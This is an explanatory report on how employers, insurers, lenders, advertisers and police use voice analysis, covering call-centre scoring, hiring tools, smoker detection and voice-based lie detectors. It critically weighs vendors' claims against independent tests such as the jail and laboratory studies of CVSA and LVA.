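Employers score recorded speech mostly in call centres, where they already record calls and grade staff. Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, runs a pharmacy call centre in Northern California with 300 agents and 2.5 million contacts a year. Its quality team used to assess two calls per agent per month with a 17-question form. Software now scores every call on active listening, empathy, effective questioning and "demonstrating ownership", according to *Kaiser Permanente Brightens the Pharmacy Experience for Customers and Staff* (2024), a case study by NICE, which supplied the software.

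### How a call becomes a score

Some products work from the words alone. The vendor MiaRec, for instance, passes call transcripts to a large language model, as Bezkorovayniy explains in *How Do My Call Transcripts Interact With The AI*. Such a model could mark the parcel agent's call against a checklist of points such as whether he apologised and gave a new delivery date.

Other products respond to the sound of speech. In 2019, a program called Cogito monitored most of the calls of about 1,700 agents at Humana Pharmacy in the United States. It warned them on screen when they spoke faster than usual or stayed silent too long, and showed an "empathy cue" when it rated their empathy as too low (Hot Air's *Machines are training human workers to be more compassionate* (2019), which reposts a press report).

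Vendors often describe their products without explaining how they calculate scores. NICE (2024) advertises a percentage scale for agents' behaviour "so you don't need to guess what a score means". But an empathy score of 80% could reflect a warm voice, the number of apologies or both, and agents would need to know which to improve their score.

Several people may see the result. At Kaiser's pharmacy, agents get feedback during calls, and team managers have dashboards and can send alerts about notable scores. A NICE manual explains how to make a dashboard show the three, four or five lowest-scored behaviours and how to open the calls behind a score. The parcel agent's manager could therefore go from a team chart to one awkward conversation in a few clicks.

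Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some call centres that use voice analysis scores only for coaching and others that feed them directly into performance evaluations. An agent who is being coached can ignore a suggestion that makes no sense for a particular call, but evaluations often leave out the circumstances of the call.

Scores can also affect pay. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, examined vendors' manuals and marketing, including material on a NICE module for performance-based pay. In one sample screen, an agent receives $1,000 based on handling time, punctuality, customer satisfaction and a quality score. The screen shows what employers can buy, but Christl stresses that it remains unclear how they use these systems.

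### The UK call-centre study

The best recent evidence on use comes from British telecoms and finance companies. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers and on interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. It found that 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. The share whose calls are analysed for sentiment is therefore probably lower, but the article gives no separate figure.

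The union representatives also reported that sentiment-related scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Variable pay is usually a small part of total pay. If an agent earns £24,000 in basic pay and normally £3,000 in variable pay, a 40% cut costs the agent £1,200, or about 4% of income. That is still a lot to lose because of a score the agent can't check. Since 40% is the upper end of what the representatives described, a typical agent may lose less.

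Some workers' performance scores dropped without explanation after their employers introduced the software. Tone analysis is one possible cause, but the software may also grade more strictly than supervisors did. A stricter scale would not change how workers rank against each other, but all of them could still lose a bonus that requires a fixed minimum score.

The study does not establish whether the software scores tone or only text, or how accurate the scores are. Managers and developers typically told staff that it analyses only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this, and many suspected that accents could affect the scores and that neurodivergent colleagues could be at a disadvantage. Accents could affect the scores even if the software analyses only transcripts, because speech recognition can get the words wrong.

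To help check whether the software scores the sound of a person's speech, an employer could have several people with different voices and accents record the same script, then compare the transcripts and the scores. If the transcripts match but the scores differ, the software is using the sound.

### Kaiser's nurses and Co-op Legal Services

Kaiser also tried scoring the nurses who give medical advice by phone. In summer 2024 it began testing a tool that assessed empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients, according to nurses cited in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). One nurse complained that the tool "would grade us wrong all the time". The nurses organised a petition, and the tests ended in November 2024, although union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. Kaiser declined to answer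 questions about the tests, including whether patients had known about them.

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, said she had struggled with technology designed to score her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. Her account fits the finding of Hickman and colleagues that hoarseness lowered predicted agreeableness in interviews. But it is one sentence in a news story that does not name the product or give scores from before and after. It is a good reason to test such software on hoarse voices, but it does not measure the harm.

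In Britain, Co-op Legal Services uses an OpenAI system to score calls about wills, probate and estates. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) recounts a Guardian report, based on a whistleblower's account, that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, awards a percentage score and gives managers pass and fail results. The company uses the data partly to look for ways to increase sales, according to *'You Are Being Watched'* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

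Neither account includes emotion or tone of voice among the things scored. Co-op's spokesman said the reviews help keep "empathy" at the heart of the service, so some criteria may concern sympathetic language, but scoring this would not require analysing the sound. The case is evidence of intensive call scoring but not of emotion recognition.

Co-op replied that it had received no formal complaints and that a recent staff survey contained no negative references to the system. But the system had been running for only a couple of months, and the employees who spoke to the press did so anonymously, so the lack of formal complaints is weak evidence that staff are content.

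Burger King is piloting a headset assistant in 500 American restaurants that detects phrases such as "please" and "thank you". The company describes it as a coaching aid and denies that it scores individuals for using those phrases.

### Voice analysis in hiring

Assessing job applicants by voice is harder than scoring calls, because the employer has only a short recording from which to predict years of work. Precire, a company in Aachen, Germany, had applicants do a short telephone interview with a computer. Its software produced a personality profile from their word choice, sentence structure and manner of speaking. In 2019 the German privacy group Digitalcourage gave Precire a BigBrotherAward, a prize for invasions of privacy. Precire later became part of VIER, a German supplier of contact-centre software.

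HireVue, an American company, used to score applicants' faces as well as their speech in recorded video interviews. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue said it had stopped analysing faces because visual analysis added little to what language already predicted. It has since said that it scores transcripts of the answers. Scoring only transcripts removes some unfair cues, such as hoarseness, but it doesn't show that the scores predict job performance.

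Independent tests of these products are rare. In 2021 the journalists Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann tried two other interview tools for MIT Technology Review. Schellmann answered the questions in English-language job interviews by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. One tool, Curious Thing, gave her six out of nine for her English. The other, MyInterview, transcribed her German as English gibberish and rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist who worked with MyInterview said the software had inferred her personality from her intonation.

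One reporter's trial shows that both tools could produce a plausible score from answers that a human interviewer would have rejected within seconds, though it cannot establish an error rate. The explanation is not reassuring either, because vocal features only weakly predict people's own personality scores.

Promoters of layered voice analysis, a technology from the Israeli company Nemesysco, say it can detect emotional states and deception from small changes in the voice, and they have marketed it for screening applicants. An employer who uses it to check an applicant's honesty is relying on lie detection, so evidence about personality scoring doesn't justify buying it.

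In 2026, applicants can't tell from the interview whether the software scores their voice or only a transcript. The camera and the questions look the same either way, and a vendor can change the method without changing the interview.

### Workplace patents

Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work (The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026)). Their patent applications cover analysing voices, gestures and faces, according to the Ukrainian report *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (InternetUA, 2026).

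These patent applications are not evidence that any of the four companies scores its employees' voices. Companies can file applications to block rivals or to keep an option open, and many of the inventions never become products. The law may also limit the market, since the European Union bans most emotion inference at work and California has moved to bar it too (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*).

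### What employers gain

Employers' most convincing reason is that two calls a month are too few to judge anyone. If an agent's scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of an average over *n* calls is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation of an agent's call scores, *s*, is 15 points. An average of two calls has a standard error of about 11 points, so one difficult customer could easily make a good agent look bad. Kaiser's pharmacy agents each handle about 700 contacts a month, and an average of 700 calls has a standard error of only 0.6 points.

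As with the naturally loud agent, averaging doesn't remove a constant error. If the software takes five points off every call because an agent is hoarse, the five-point gap in the average over 700 calls is about nine times the standard error, which looks like solid proof that the agent lacks empathy.

Scoring every call can also reveal common problems and training needs, as Pannini and Benassi acknowledge. NICE reports that at Kaiser's pharmacy, average handling time fell by 14% within a year and customer sentiment improved. But NICE's software both prompted the agents and measured the sentiment, so the improvement may partly reflect agents learning to say things that score well. NiCE's *Case Study*, another account of the same project, quotes a Kaiser manager as saying only that sentiment "hasn't dipped". It also reports that satisfaction scores from J.D. Power, an outside research firm,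 stayed above 940, which suggests that faster calls did not make customers unhappy.

Some companies also present monitoring as a way to protect staff. CMSWire's *Sanity check your contact center agents, not just your algorithms* describes software that monitors staff for stress, heavy mental load and the risk of burnout. An employer may not need voice analysis for this. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* reports that in a study at a South Korean call centre, logs from the call-centre software detected workers' stress better than wearable sensors did. An employer who knows that back-to-back complaints exhaust people can also schedule longer breaks without measuring anyone's stress.

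### Effects on staff

Evidence on stress conflicts with claims that these tools improve wellbeing. The Markup cites a 2023 academic survey of call centres in four countries, in which nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Surveys like this can't fully separate the effects of the software from those of the workplace, because companies that push their staff hard may also be more likely to buy monitoring tools.

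How managers use the results seems to matter a great deal. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) combined interviews with data on 1,894 American call-centre workers. They concluded that unions can reduce the emotional exhaustion associated with monitoring by pressing for fair practices that help workers develop. Kaiser's pharmacy included union representatives in its pilot, and its manager said the aim was to help agents, "not to penalize them". NICE reports that 94% of the agents use the live guidance, though they may do so because their manager expects it.

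Scoring can also lead people to express emotion just to meet the scoring criteria. An advice nurse at Kaiser told the magazine of the union National Nurses United that she had to say "I'm sorry" a certain number of times per call, even when a patient with chest pains needed more urgent attention. She argued that her tone already conveyed sympathy. It is unclear from the magazine's account whether a person or a program counted the apologies, and employers gave agents scripts long before they had such software. Automation extends the requirement from a few sampled calls to every call.

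Other nurses described holding back. One told The Markup that she had wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis, but stopped because she feared that a long call and departures from the script would lower her monthly score and lead to a reprimand. She had also given up humour with patients because she knew the calls were recorded. The call with the elderly woman took place in 2025, after tests of the empathy tool had ended, so the nurse's account is evidence that monitoring can discourage people from speaking freely, but not that emotion scoring did so here. Kaiser denies using average handling time to assess performance.

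Scoring employees' tone of voice could discourage them from speaking naturally. An agent who takes calls about parcels might avoid a joke that software could mistake for sarcasm, or keep sounding cheerful with a caller whose parcel contained her late mother's ring. He might also hide signs of a bad day, which would make the software less useful for detecting stress.

### When people review the scores

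A person who listens to a call can notice things the score leaves out, such as a bad line or a customer who was shouting before the agent spoke. In some of the British call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a low-scoring call, but in others reviews are hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge it more easily and a manager could correct its mistakes. This finding concerns how fair the process feels to workers, who may consider it fair even if most errors go uncorrected.

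Review fails most obviously when the manager doesn't understand the score, and many managers in the British study appeared to know little about how the algorithms worked. Seeing "empathy: 55%" before listening may also lead a manager to hear the voice as cold. Vendors can treat disagreement over scores as a problem to remove. NICE, for example, advertises that its product will "eliminate agent quality score disputes".

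Using automated scoring to save time can also leave soft skills without human review. At Kaiser's pharmacy, it replaced seven questions that human reviewers used to answer, mostly about soft skills, and cut evaluation time by about half. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether agents followed procedures, but they stopped checking empathy, which is much harder for software to judge than whether an agent read out the right instructions.

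Reviewing calls one at a time also tends to miss small, constant errors. If a hoarse agent gets 77% instead of 82% on every call, no single score looks wrong enough to challenge, yet the lower scores could cost her a bonus every month.

To check whether the software has mistaken an agent's hoarseness for coldness, a reviewer who doesn't make the same mistake would have to score a random sample of her calls without seeing the software's results. If the differences between the two sets of scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 36 calls would give a standard error of 2.5 points, just enough to detect an average gap of five points. At four minutes a call, that is 2.4 hours of listening per agent, or 720 hours for a centre with 300 agents.

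## What do insurers, lenders and advertisers learn from customers' voices?

The best-documented case of a company judging customers by the sound of their voices comes from life insurance, and it concerns smoking, not mood or personality. The evidence for lending consists of pilots and vendors' claims, while the evidence for advertising is mostly patents and one small experiment. Customers are less likely than employees to find out that their voices were scored, since nobody coaches them on the result.

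### Life insurance

In August 2021, Verisk (2021), an American company that sells data and software to insurers, announced a deal with Management Research Services (MRS), which carries out medical interviews by phone. MRS records the interviews with the customer's consent, and Verisk's software would analyse them to flag probable tobacco users. MRS would then send a small percentage of applicants for laboratory tests and let most of the others skip them. The announcement documents that MRS adopted the software, but not how many applicants it later screened this way.

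Insurers have a strong motive to find smokers. *Smoke Signals* (De Zilwa, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), Verisk's white paper on the product, reports that smokers can pay up to three times as much as nonsmokers and that as many as 47% of smokers who apply don't admit to smoking. Tobacco smoke can damage the vocal folds, which lowers the voice and makes its pitch and loudness less steady. The product uses three programs to score each recording for these signs and a fourth to combine their results. One of the three uses a method from emotion recognition and calculates more than 6,000 statistics from the sound.

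Verisk claims that the model correctly identifies smokers 85% of the time. A footnote restricts this to the 4% of voices that the model rated most likely to belong to smokers, and seems to mean that 85% of the people in this group did smoke. The main dataset had about 600 speakers, a fifth of them smokers. On those numbers, the model would flag 24 people, about 20 of whom would be smokers, and miss the other 100 smokers. Verisk added other data, so these figures are rough. A flag would be less reliable among applicants who say they don't smoke, because fewer of them are smokers. If 4% of these applicants smoke, the same model would flag about 15 people in 1,000, and fewer than half of those would be smokers.

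A flag like that can still make money. Suppose a laboratory test costs the insurer *c*, each smoker it finds pays *G* more in premiums, and a share *p* of the people it tests are smokers. Testing pays when

$$p\,G > c$$

If a test costs an insurer $50 and smokers pay $500 a year more than non-smokers, testing pays for itself within a year once more than 10% of the people tested smoke. Suppose 10,000 applicants say they don't smoke, but 4% of them do. Testing 400 applicants at random would cost $20,000 and find about 16 smokers, who would pay about $8,000 more in the first year. If a voice program chose the 400 and 80 of them smoked, the insurer would collect an extra $40,000 for the same $20,000, even though four out of five people it chose didn't smoke.

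The 320 nonsmokers lose little, because the laboratory test clears nearly all of them. If the insurer skipped the test and charged everyone on the list the higher premium, it would collect another $160,000 a year from them, minus what it lost when some switched to a competitor. No such test exists to correct the program's mistakes about a gloomy mood or an anxious temperament.

No public evidence shows an insurer setting prices by personality or emotion inferred from a voice. However, De Zilwa and colleagues list depression, dementia and Parkinson's disease among the conditions that may be detectable from a voice, and write that Verisk was working to extend its system to other characteristics of interest to life insurers. They also suggest that an online application could ask people to record a short statement, perhaps confirming that their answers are true. The software could then analyse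 the recording, which an applicant might take for a kind of signature.

These were a vendor's plans, and the science did not yet support them. Experts from Europe and North America needed a formal process in 2024 and 2025 just to agree on what separates a voice measurement from a validated sign of disease, according to the Luxembourg Institute of Health's *Predicting disease through voice recordings and AI*.

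Clearspeed, another vendor, screens applicants' spoken answers to a few yes-or-no questions for signs of risk, which is closer to lie detection than to health assessment. On a sales page titled *Protect the integrity of your loan portfolio*, the company says its product cut testing costs by 44% at a "large US life insurer". It doesn't name the insurer, so outsiders can't check the figure.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) lists biometric data, credit scores and social media habits among the outside information that life insurers may use. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) explains that insurers must document principles for how they design, use and monitor such data and the models built on it. The regulator extended the rule to car and health insurers in October 2025. "Biometric data"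 is a broad category, so its inclusion isn't evidence that any insurer in Colorado scores voices.

### Lending

Voicesense, an Israeli company, sells a "Loan Default Predictor" that needs only a minute of conversation, according to its entry in the software directory Slashdot. The main public evidence for the product is a trial with a bank, described in Biometric Update's *Extension of voice biometrics to predict health and behavior raises privacy concerns*. In the trial, 6% of customers in the software's low-risk group defaulted, compared with 27% in its high-risk group.

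If the difference is real, it could be worth a lot of money. Suppose each group has 1,000 borrowers, and the bank earns $100 from each borrower who repays and loses $500 on each who defaults. The bank would make $64,000 on the low-risk group and lose $62,000 on the high-risk group. It would therefore do best by refusing the whole high-risk group, including the 730 people who would have repaid.

The published figures don't include the size of the two groups or show whether the software did better than the bank's ordinary credit score. If the high-risk customers also had low incomes and missed payments on file, the bank may have learned nothing new from their voices. Satrajit Ghosh, a scientist at MIT, told reporters that he doesn't take such claims for granted without proof that they have been validated on a large and varied enough group of people.

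No independent test of the product appears to have been published. Catlin (2019) reported that Voicesense claimed to be "in discussions" with banks, which does not show that any bank used the product to make decisions. The company also describes its software as "free from cultural bias" in a directory run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency. That is a bold claim, because other voice software becomes much less accurate when it is used on a different language, or even a different dataset.

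The closest academic study gives little evidence that lenders can judge credit risk from a borrower's voice. Lee (2021), in *Determining Personal Credit Rating through Voice Analysis*, analysed a South Korean savings bank's phone calls with fifteen borrowers who had defaulted within three months, most of them in their forties and fifties. Lee compared the pitch of their voices in true and false answers, and before and after they defaulted, and concluded that changes in pitch could help lenders rate credit. But the paper reports no accuracy figure and no test on new borrowers. People who have just defaulted may also sound strained because they are in debt, while a lender has to decide whether to lend before any default.

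Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, a bank in the Philippines, has piloted software from Bizbaz, a Singapore company that says it can build a credit profile from 30 seconds of speech on any subject (DigFin, *Bank RCBC pilots Bizbaz for voice-only credit scores*). The software is appealing there because about 44% of adults have no bank account and many small businesses have no credit record. The bank said it wanted to add to its credit process, not replace it.

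Hayk Hakobyan, a co-founder of Bizbaz, said the software gives a lot of weight to conscientiousness, because it tends to last for a decade or more, and treats burnout as a risk that passes within months. The pilot's results are not documented. The interview programs that Hickman and colleagues tested barely predicted self-rated conscientiousness even with words and faces to analyze, so there is little reason to expect much from 30 seconds of sound. But if the burnout score is right, the bank has learned something about an applicant's health that she didn't choose to disclose.

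In Nigeria, Lendsqr, which supplies software to lenders, has developed a model that scores voice and video during loan applications. Condia's *Lendsqr launches voice, video AI for loan assessments* gives its early accuracy as "up to 76%". That figure means little without the share of borrowers who repay, because a program that predicted repayment for everyone would be right for exactly that share.

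The evidence is better for what borrowers write. *When Words Sweat* analyzed more than 18,000 written loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site, and found that the wording helped predict default even after allowing for financial and demographic data. A product that transcribes speech might therefore predict default to some extent even if tone adds nothing. A lender could test whether tone helps by scoring the same applicants three ways: from its usual data, from that data plus transcripts, and from both plus the sound. A patent application on USPTO.report asserts that emotions in borrowers' voices have a "high correlation" with loan outcomes, but filing one doesn't require such a test.

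### Advertising and voice assistants

In October 2018, Amazon obtained a patent that, according to *From Speech to Data* (Ma and Chen, 2024), covers using voice data to infer people's physical and emotional states for targeted advertising. In the patent's example, a user coughs and sniffles while telling a voice assistant she is hungry, and the assistant suggests chicken soup and then cough drops.

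Amazon has claimed less for its actual product. In ABC News' *Collection of voice data for profit raises privacy fears*, a spokesperson said Alexa could recognise a positive, negative or neutral tone in a request but was "not designed to detect distinct emotions". The spokesperson said the aim was to notice when customers were frustrated with Alexa itself.

Spotify obtained a patent in January 2021 on recommending music based partly on a listener's emotional state, gender, age and accent, inferred from speech. When the campaign group Access Now objected, Spotify replied in April 2021 that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to.

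Google promised in 2019 to keep audio recordings from its home devices separate from advertising, but said it might use people's interactions with its assistant to personalise ads. The words of a request for school lunch recipes could therefore affect which ads someone sees. Ma and Chen wanted to know whether the speaker's voice also affected them.

The researchers created Google accounts for invented people and had a program search the web in character, repeating 60 searches ten times for one of the profiles. Google then filled in eight categories that it uses to choose ads, such as income, education and parenting. They then stopped all browsing and played synthetic speech to a Google smart speaker, using a male voice for accounts that Google had classed as female and vice versa. Some commands were neutral, such as setting and cancelling a timer, while others hinted at the speaker's job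 or income.

| Account | Commands | Changes in the eight ad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Built from browsing | About 50 neutral | Income and education both rose |
| Built from browsing and earlier voice commands | About 50 neutral, in a different voice | None |
| New | 10 revealing | Google filled in seven categories |
| Built from browsing | About 50 revealing | Relationship, income and industry |
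| The same account | 100 more revealing | Education and employer size |

Ma and Chen conclude that Google uses voice recordings for profiling, and in their summary they highlight changes in up to five of the eight categories. That figure matches the last two rows, where the words alone could explain the changes. The changes after neutral commands are more interesting. In one case, the employment categories changed after someone asked the speaker about the capital of Brazil. But the paper describes no comparison account that the researchers left alone for the same period, so Google might still have been updating the profile from the earlier browsing.

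Even the gender assigned to the established accounts stayed the same, despite the mismatched voices. However, Google classed the user of one new account as female after a female voice gave it commands that suggested a married man in finance. This suggests that the sound of the voice had an effect, but with only one account, a guess would have had an even chance of giving the same answer.

The experiment suggests that talking to a smart speaker can change an advertising profile, which is consistent with Google's stated policy. It doesn't show that Google analyses tone. A stronger test would be to play the same commands to ten new accounts in a male voice and ten in a female voice, and play nothing to another ten.

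Users have also lost some control over their recordings. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that let owners of certain Echo speakers keep the audio of their requests on the device. They could still tell Amazon not to save recordings, but the audio had to be sent to Amazon's servers.

### From inference to influence

A company uses a score to influence a customer when it treats her differently because of it. Suppose the woman with the late parcel needs it for a birthday tomorrow. A program that detected urgency in her voice could prompt the agent to quote £12 for express delivery instead of the usual £8, or to wait until she sounded relieved before offering her membership. It could also route her to an agent who is good with angry people.

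Turow (2021) wrote in *Voice profiling by companies is dangerous, discriminatory* that many contact centres already manage callers according to what they think a person's voice or choice of words reveals. A Hungarian bank used software to decide which dissatisfied callers to ring back, until the country's data protection authority fined it.

Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania made the fullest study of the industry for his book *The Voice Catchers* (2021). He says in TechCentral that he read more than a thousand trade and news articles, analysed dozens of patents and interviewed 43 people in the field. He concluded that companies were in the early stages of a "voice-profiling revolution". Articles, patents and interviews are good evidence of what companies sell and hope for, but they can't show that a mood score makes anyone buy more. Some of his best-known examples also describe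 what companies might do in the future, such as the ones he gave ABC News of an insurer that raises rates after detecting illness in a voice and a restaurant that refuses a booking because of a caller's tone.

In *Privacy in Speech Technology* (2023; final version in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, November 2025), Tom Bäckström, a speech researcher at Aalto University, lists price gouging among the main threats. For example, an insurer could charge a higher premium to someone whose voice shows signs of depression, and a seller could raise a product's price for a customer whose voice shows signs of emotion. Recommendation systems that use the voice could also become biased by age, religion or ethnicity in ways that would be almost impossible to monitor.

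Bäckström distinguishes attacks on a chosen person, often someone famous, from opportunistic attacks on a large pool of ordinary people, which are more likely to succeed but gain less from each success. A company that profiles all its callers falls into the second group. Its customers have already given it their recordings for another purpose, so it doesn't need to steal them.

He is more cautious about what companies can do today. In Aalto University's *Your voice gives away valuable personal information*, he says the technology for extracting all this information is "not quite there yet". In Live Science's *Your own voice could be your biggest privacy threat*, he said that it wasn't yet in use, though many of the necessary tools are already available. He hadn't heard of anyone being caught misusing it, but didn't know whether that was because nobody had done it or because nobody had looked.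 Verisk's 2021 deal suggests that his claim that the technology isn't in use is slightly too reassuring, at least for smoking, but it still seems fair for setting prices by mood.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether customers act differently when a company times offers to the mood inferred from their voices, or matches them with agents by inferred temperament. *Carrots or sticks in debt collection services* comes closest, analysing the voices and words in 3,204 calls from a consumer finance company in East Asia to identify which approaches lead people to repay. But these were ordinary calls rather than an experiment, so collectors may have spoken more gently to customers who were going to pay anyway.

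A company could test whether timing offers to callers' moods increases sales by giving a random half of its callers offers timed this way and the other half ordinary ones. If 2% of callers normally buy and better timing raises this to 2.2%, the company would need about 80,000 callers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large call centre could run a test of that size but most academics could not, and a company that got a positive result would have little reason to publish it.

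A shop could train a program on recordings of callers who accepted or refused a higher price, and the program would learn which features of the voice predicted the answer. It might then charge distressed people more without labeling their mood, so there would be no emotion score for a customer or regulator to find.

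## Can police, insurers and public agencies detect lies or threats from a voice?

In independent tests, two voice-based lie detectors sold to police forces did about as well as guessing. Vendors offer newer products to insurers, armies and border agencies as "risk assessment" instead of lie detection. One of the most prominent is Clearspeed, which also screens life insurance applicants. No one appears to have published an independent test of its accuracy.

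### From sound to stress to lying

Voice stress analysis is claimed to reveal stress or deception from small changes in the voice. The makers of one American product, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), say it detects "microtremors" caused by the stress of lying. By 2008 they claimed more than 1,400 law enforcement agencies as users, according to *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), an article from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

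Nemesysco says its layered voice analysis (LVA) works differently. *Stress and Deception in Speech* (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009) quotes training materials that describe "8000 mathematical algorithms" applied to "129 voice frequencies", but the researchers could not work out from this what the program measures. Nemesysco also claims that LVA detects condescension, physical attraction and many other states. According to a blog post that Schneier recommends in *Lie Detector Charlatans* (2009), the company's early marketing suggested a 98% success rate at spotting evil intent in airline passengers.

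A program that detects lies from a voice has to infer stress from the sound and then deception from the stress. The first step has some scientific support, because pitch tends to rise with arousal. But *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening* notes that studies disagree even about how fear sounds.

The second step is weaker because, as The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* points out, measuring stress is not the same as measuring deception. Some people lie calmly. If the caller's parcel never arrives and she truthfully claims £300 from her home insurer, her voice may still shake because she needs the money or fears that nobody will believe her.

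Errors at the two steps add up. Suppose 70% of liars and 40% of honest callers are tense, and a program judges whether a caller is tense correctly 80% of the time. The chances of a flag are

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{lie}) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest}) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

Even a perfect stress detector would flag 40% of the honest callers.

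### Tests in a jail and a laboratory

Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, tested both programs on people with a real reason to lie. They asked 319 men arrested within the previous 24 hours about recent use of five drugs, then tested their urine. Both companies approved the questions, and their own examiners also interpreted the results.

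On average across the five drugs, the programs caught 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, puts their accuracy at about 50%, no better than flipping a coin.

Harnsberger and colleagues tested LVA under tighter controls. They recruited people with strong views on subjects such as gun control and had them say the opposite of what they believed, after leading them to think their peers would hear. In other recordings, the volunteers told the truth while expecting electric shocks. The researchers measured pulse, skin response and reported anxiety, and kept only the 48 people whose stress had more than doubled. They tested LVA on a neutral sentence from each recording, so that the words gave no clue.

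| Test | Program | Who used it | Lies flagged | Truthful statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | CVSA | Interviewers | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
| Jail | CVSA | Company examiner | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |
| Jail | LVA | Interviewers | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) |
| Jail | LVA | Company examiners | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) |
| Laboratory | LVA | Researchers | 47% | 50% |
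| Laboratory | LVA | Instructors chosen by the manufacturer | 47% | 55% |

In the jail, LVA's own examiners flagged 48 answers, and only three of them (6%) were lies. Picking answers at random would have done slightly better, since 9% of all the answers were lies. The examiners still classified 85% of the answers correctly because most people told the truth, but a program that never flagged anyone would have classified 91% correctly.

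The interviewers had only a week's training but did better with LVA than the company's examiners. Ten of the 42 answers the interviewers flagged were lies. They had spoken to the arrestees in person, so they may have noticed other signs of lying and let those signs influence how they read the program's output. Harnsberger and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the successes that police report with LVA.

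The laboratory study also used a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of lies flagged, *F* is the share of truthful statements flagged, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the device cannot tell lies from truthful statements, and the researchers treated 1 as the minimum for a useful device. LVA scored between −0.40 and 0.30 in every comparison. It also failed at the earlier step of detecting stress. When the researchers ran it, it flagged 48% of the stressed recordings and 61% of the unstressed ones.

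CVSA did no better in the laboratory. *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008) reports that it caught about 50–65% of what it was meant to detect, with a false-alarm rate at least as high.

LVA flagged about half of the truthful recordings. If laboratory lies carried too little risk to cause real stress, as defenders of these products argue, the program should have flagged very few recordings. The argument also doesn't apply to the arrestees, who had something to lose. A better objection is that these tests are more than 15 years old and can't show how newer software would perform. A vendor that has improved its product could let outsiders repeat the tests.

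### A critique and a legal threat

Eriksson and Lacerda (2007), two Swedish professors of phonetics, reviewed the evidence on both kinds of device in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*. They found no scientific support for the manufacturers' claims, placed LVA "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum", and concluded that the machines perform at chance level.

Nemesysco and its founder, Amir Liberman, complained to the publisher, Equinox, that the article was defamatory and inaccurate. The Local (2009) reports that the company demanded that Equinox withdraw it. Equinox removed the article from its website in December 2008 but left the abstract, and agreed to print a letter from the company. Liberman called the article more a personal attack than a scientific analysis, and the two professors accused the company of trying to stifle free inquiry (Physics Today's *Voice analyzer paper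 sparks lawsuit threat* (2009)).

In its note, the publisher accepts that the journal should have invited Nemesysco to comment before publication, but does not identify any scientific error in the article. LVA also performed at chance level in the laboratory test published a few months later.

### Does the machine scare people into honesty?

Some supporters say that a lie detector is useful even if it can't detect lies, because people who believe it works will tell the truth. The jail study offers some evidence for this. Among arrestees who tested positive for drugs, 14% denied all recent drug use when they thought a computer was checking their answers, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software.

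The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The surveys took place about three years apart, and the earlier one lasted 20 minutes instead of five. Denials fell more among marijuana users (from 33% to 11%) than among cocaine users (from 52% to 46%).

If people lie less because they believe a machine can catch them, a fake device might work just as well until they learned it was fake. Bluffing can also put innocent people at risk. The National Institute of Justice mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used voice stress analysis. An innocent suspect who is told that a computer has detected a lie may decide that denial is hopeless.

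### The British benefit trials

From 2007 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid for trials of Nemesysco's technology on people claiming benefits, under the name "voice risk analysis". Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010), in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, describe how a call worked:

1. The operator asked for simple facts, such as name and address, so that the software could learn the claimant's normal voice.
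2. The operator read out set questions about income, savings and circumstances.
3. If the software judged an answer risky, a message flashed on the screen and the operator heard a beep. The script did not allow follow-up questions at this point.
4. The operator put the claimant on hold and chose what to do next, based on the alerts, the claimant's manner and personal experience. High-risk claimants could face a second call, a request for documents or a formal interview.

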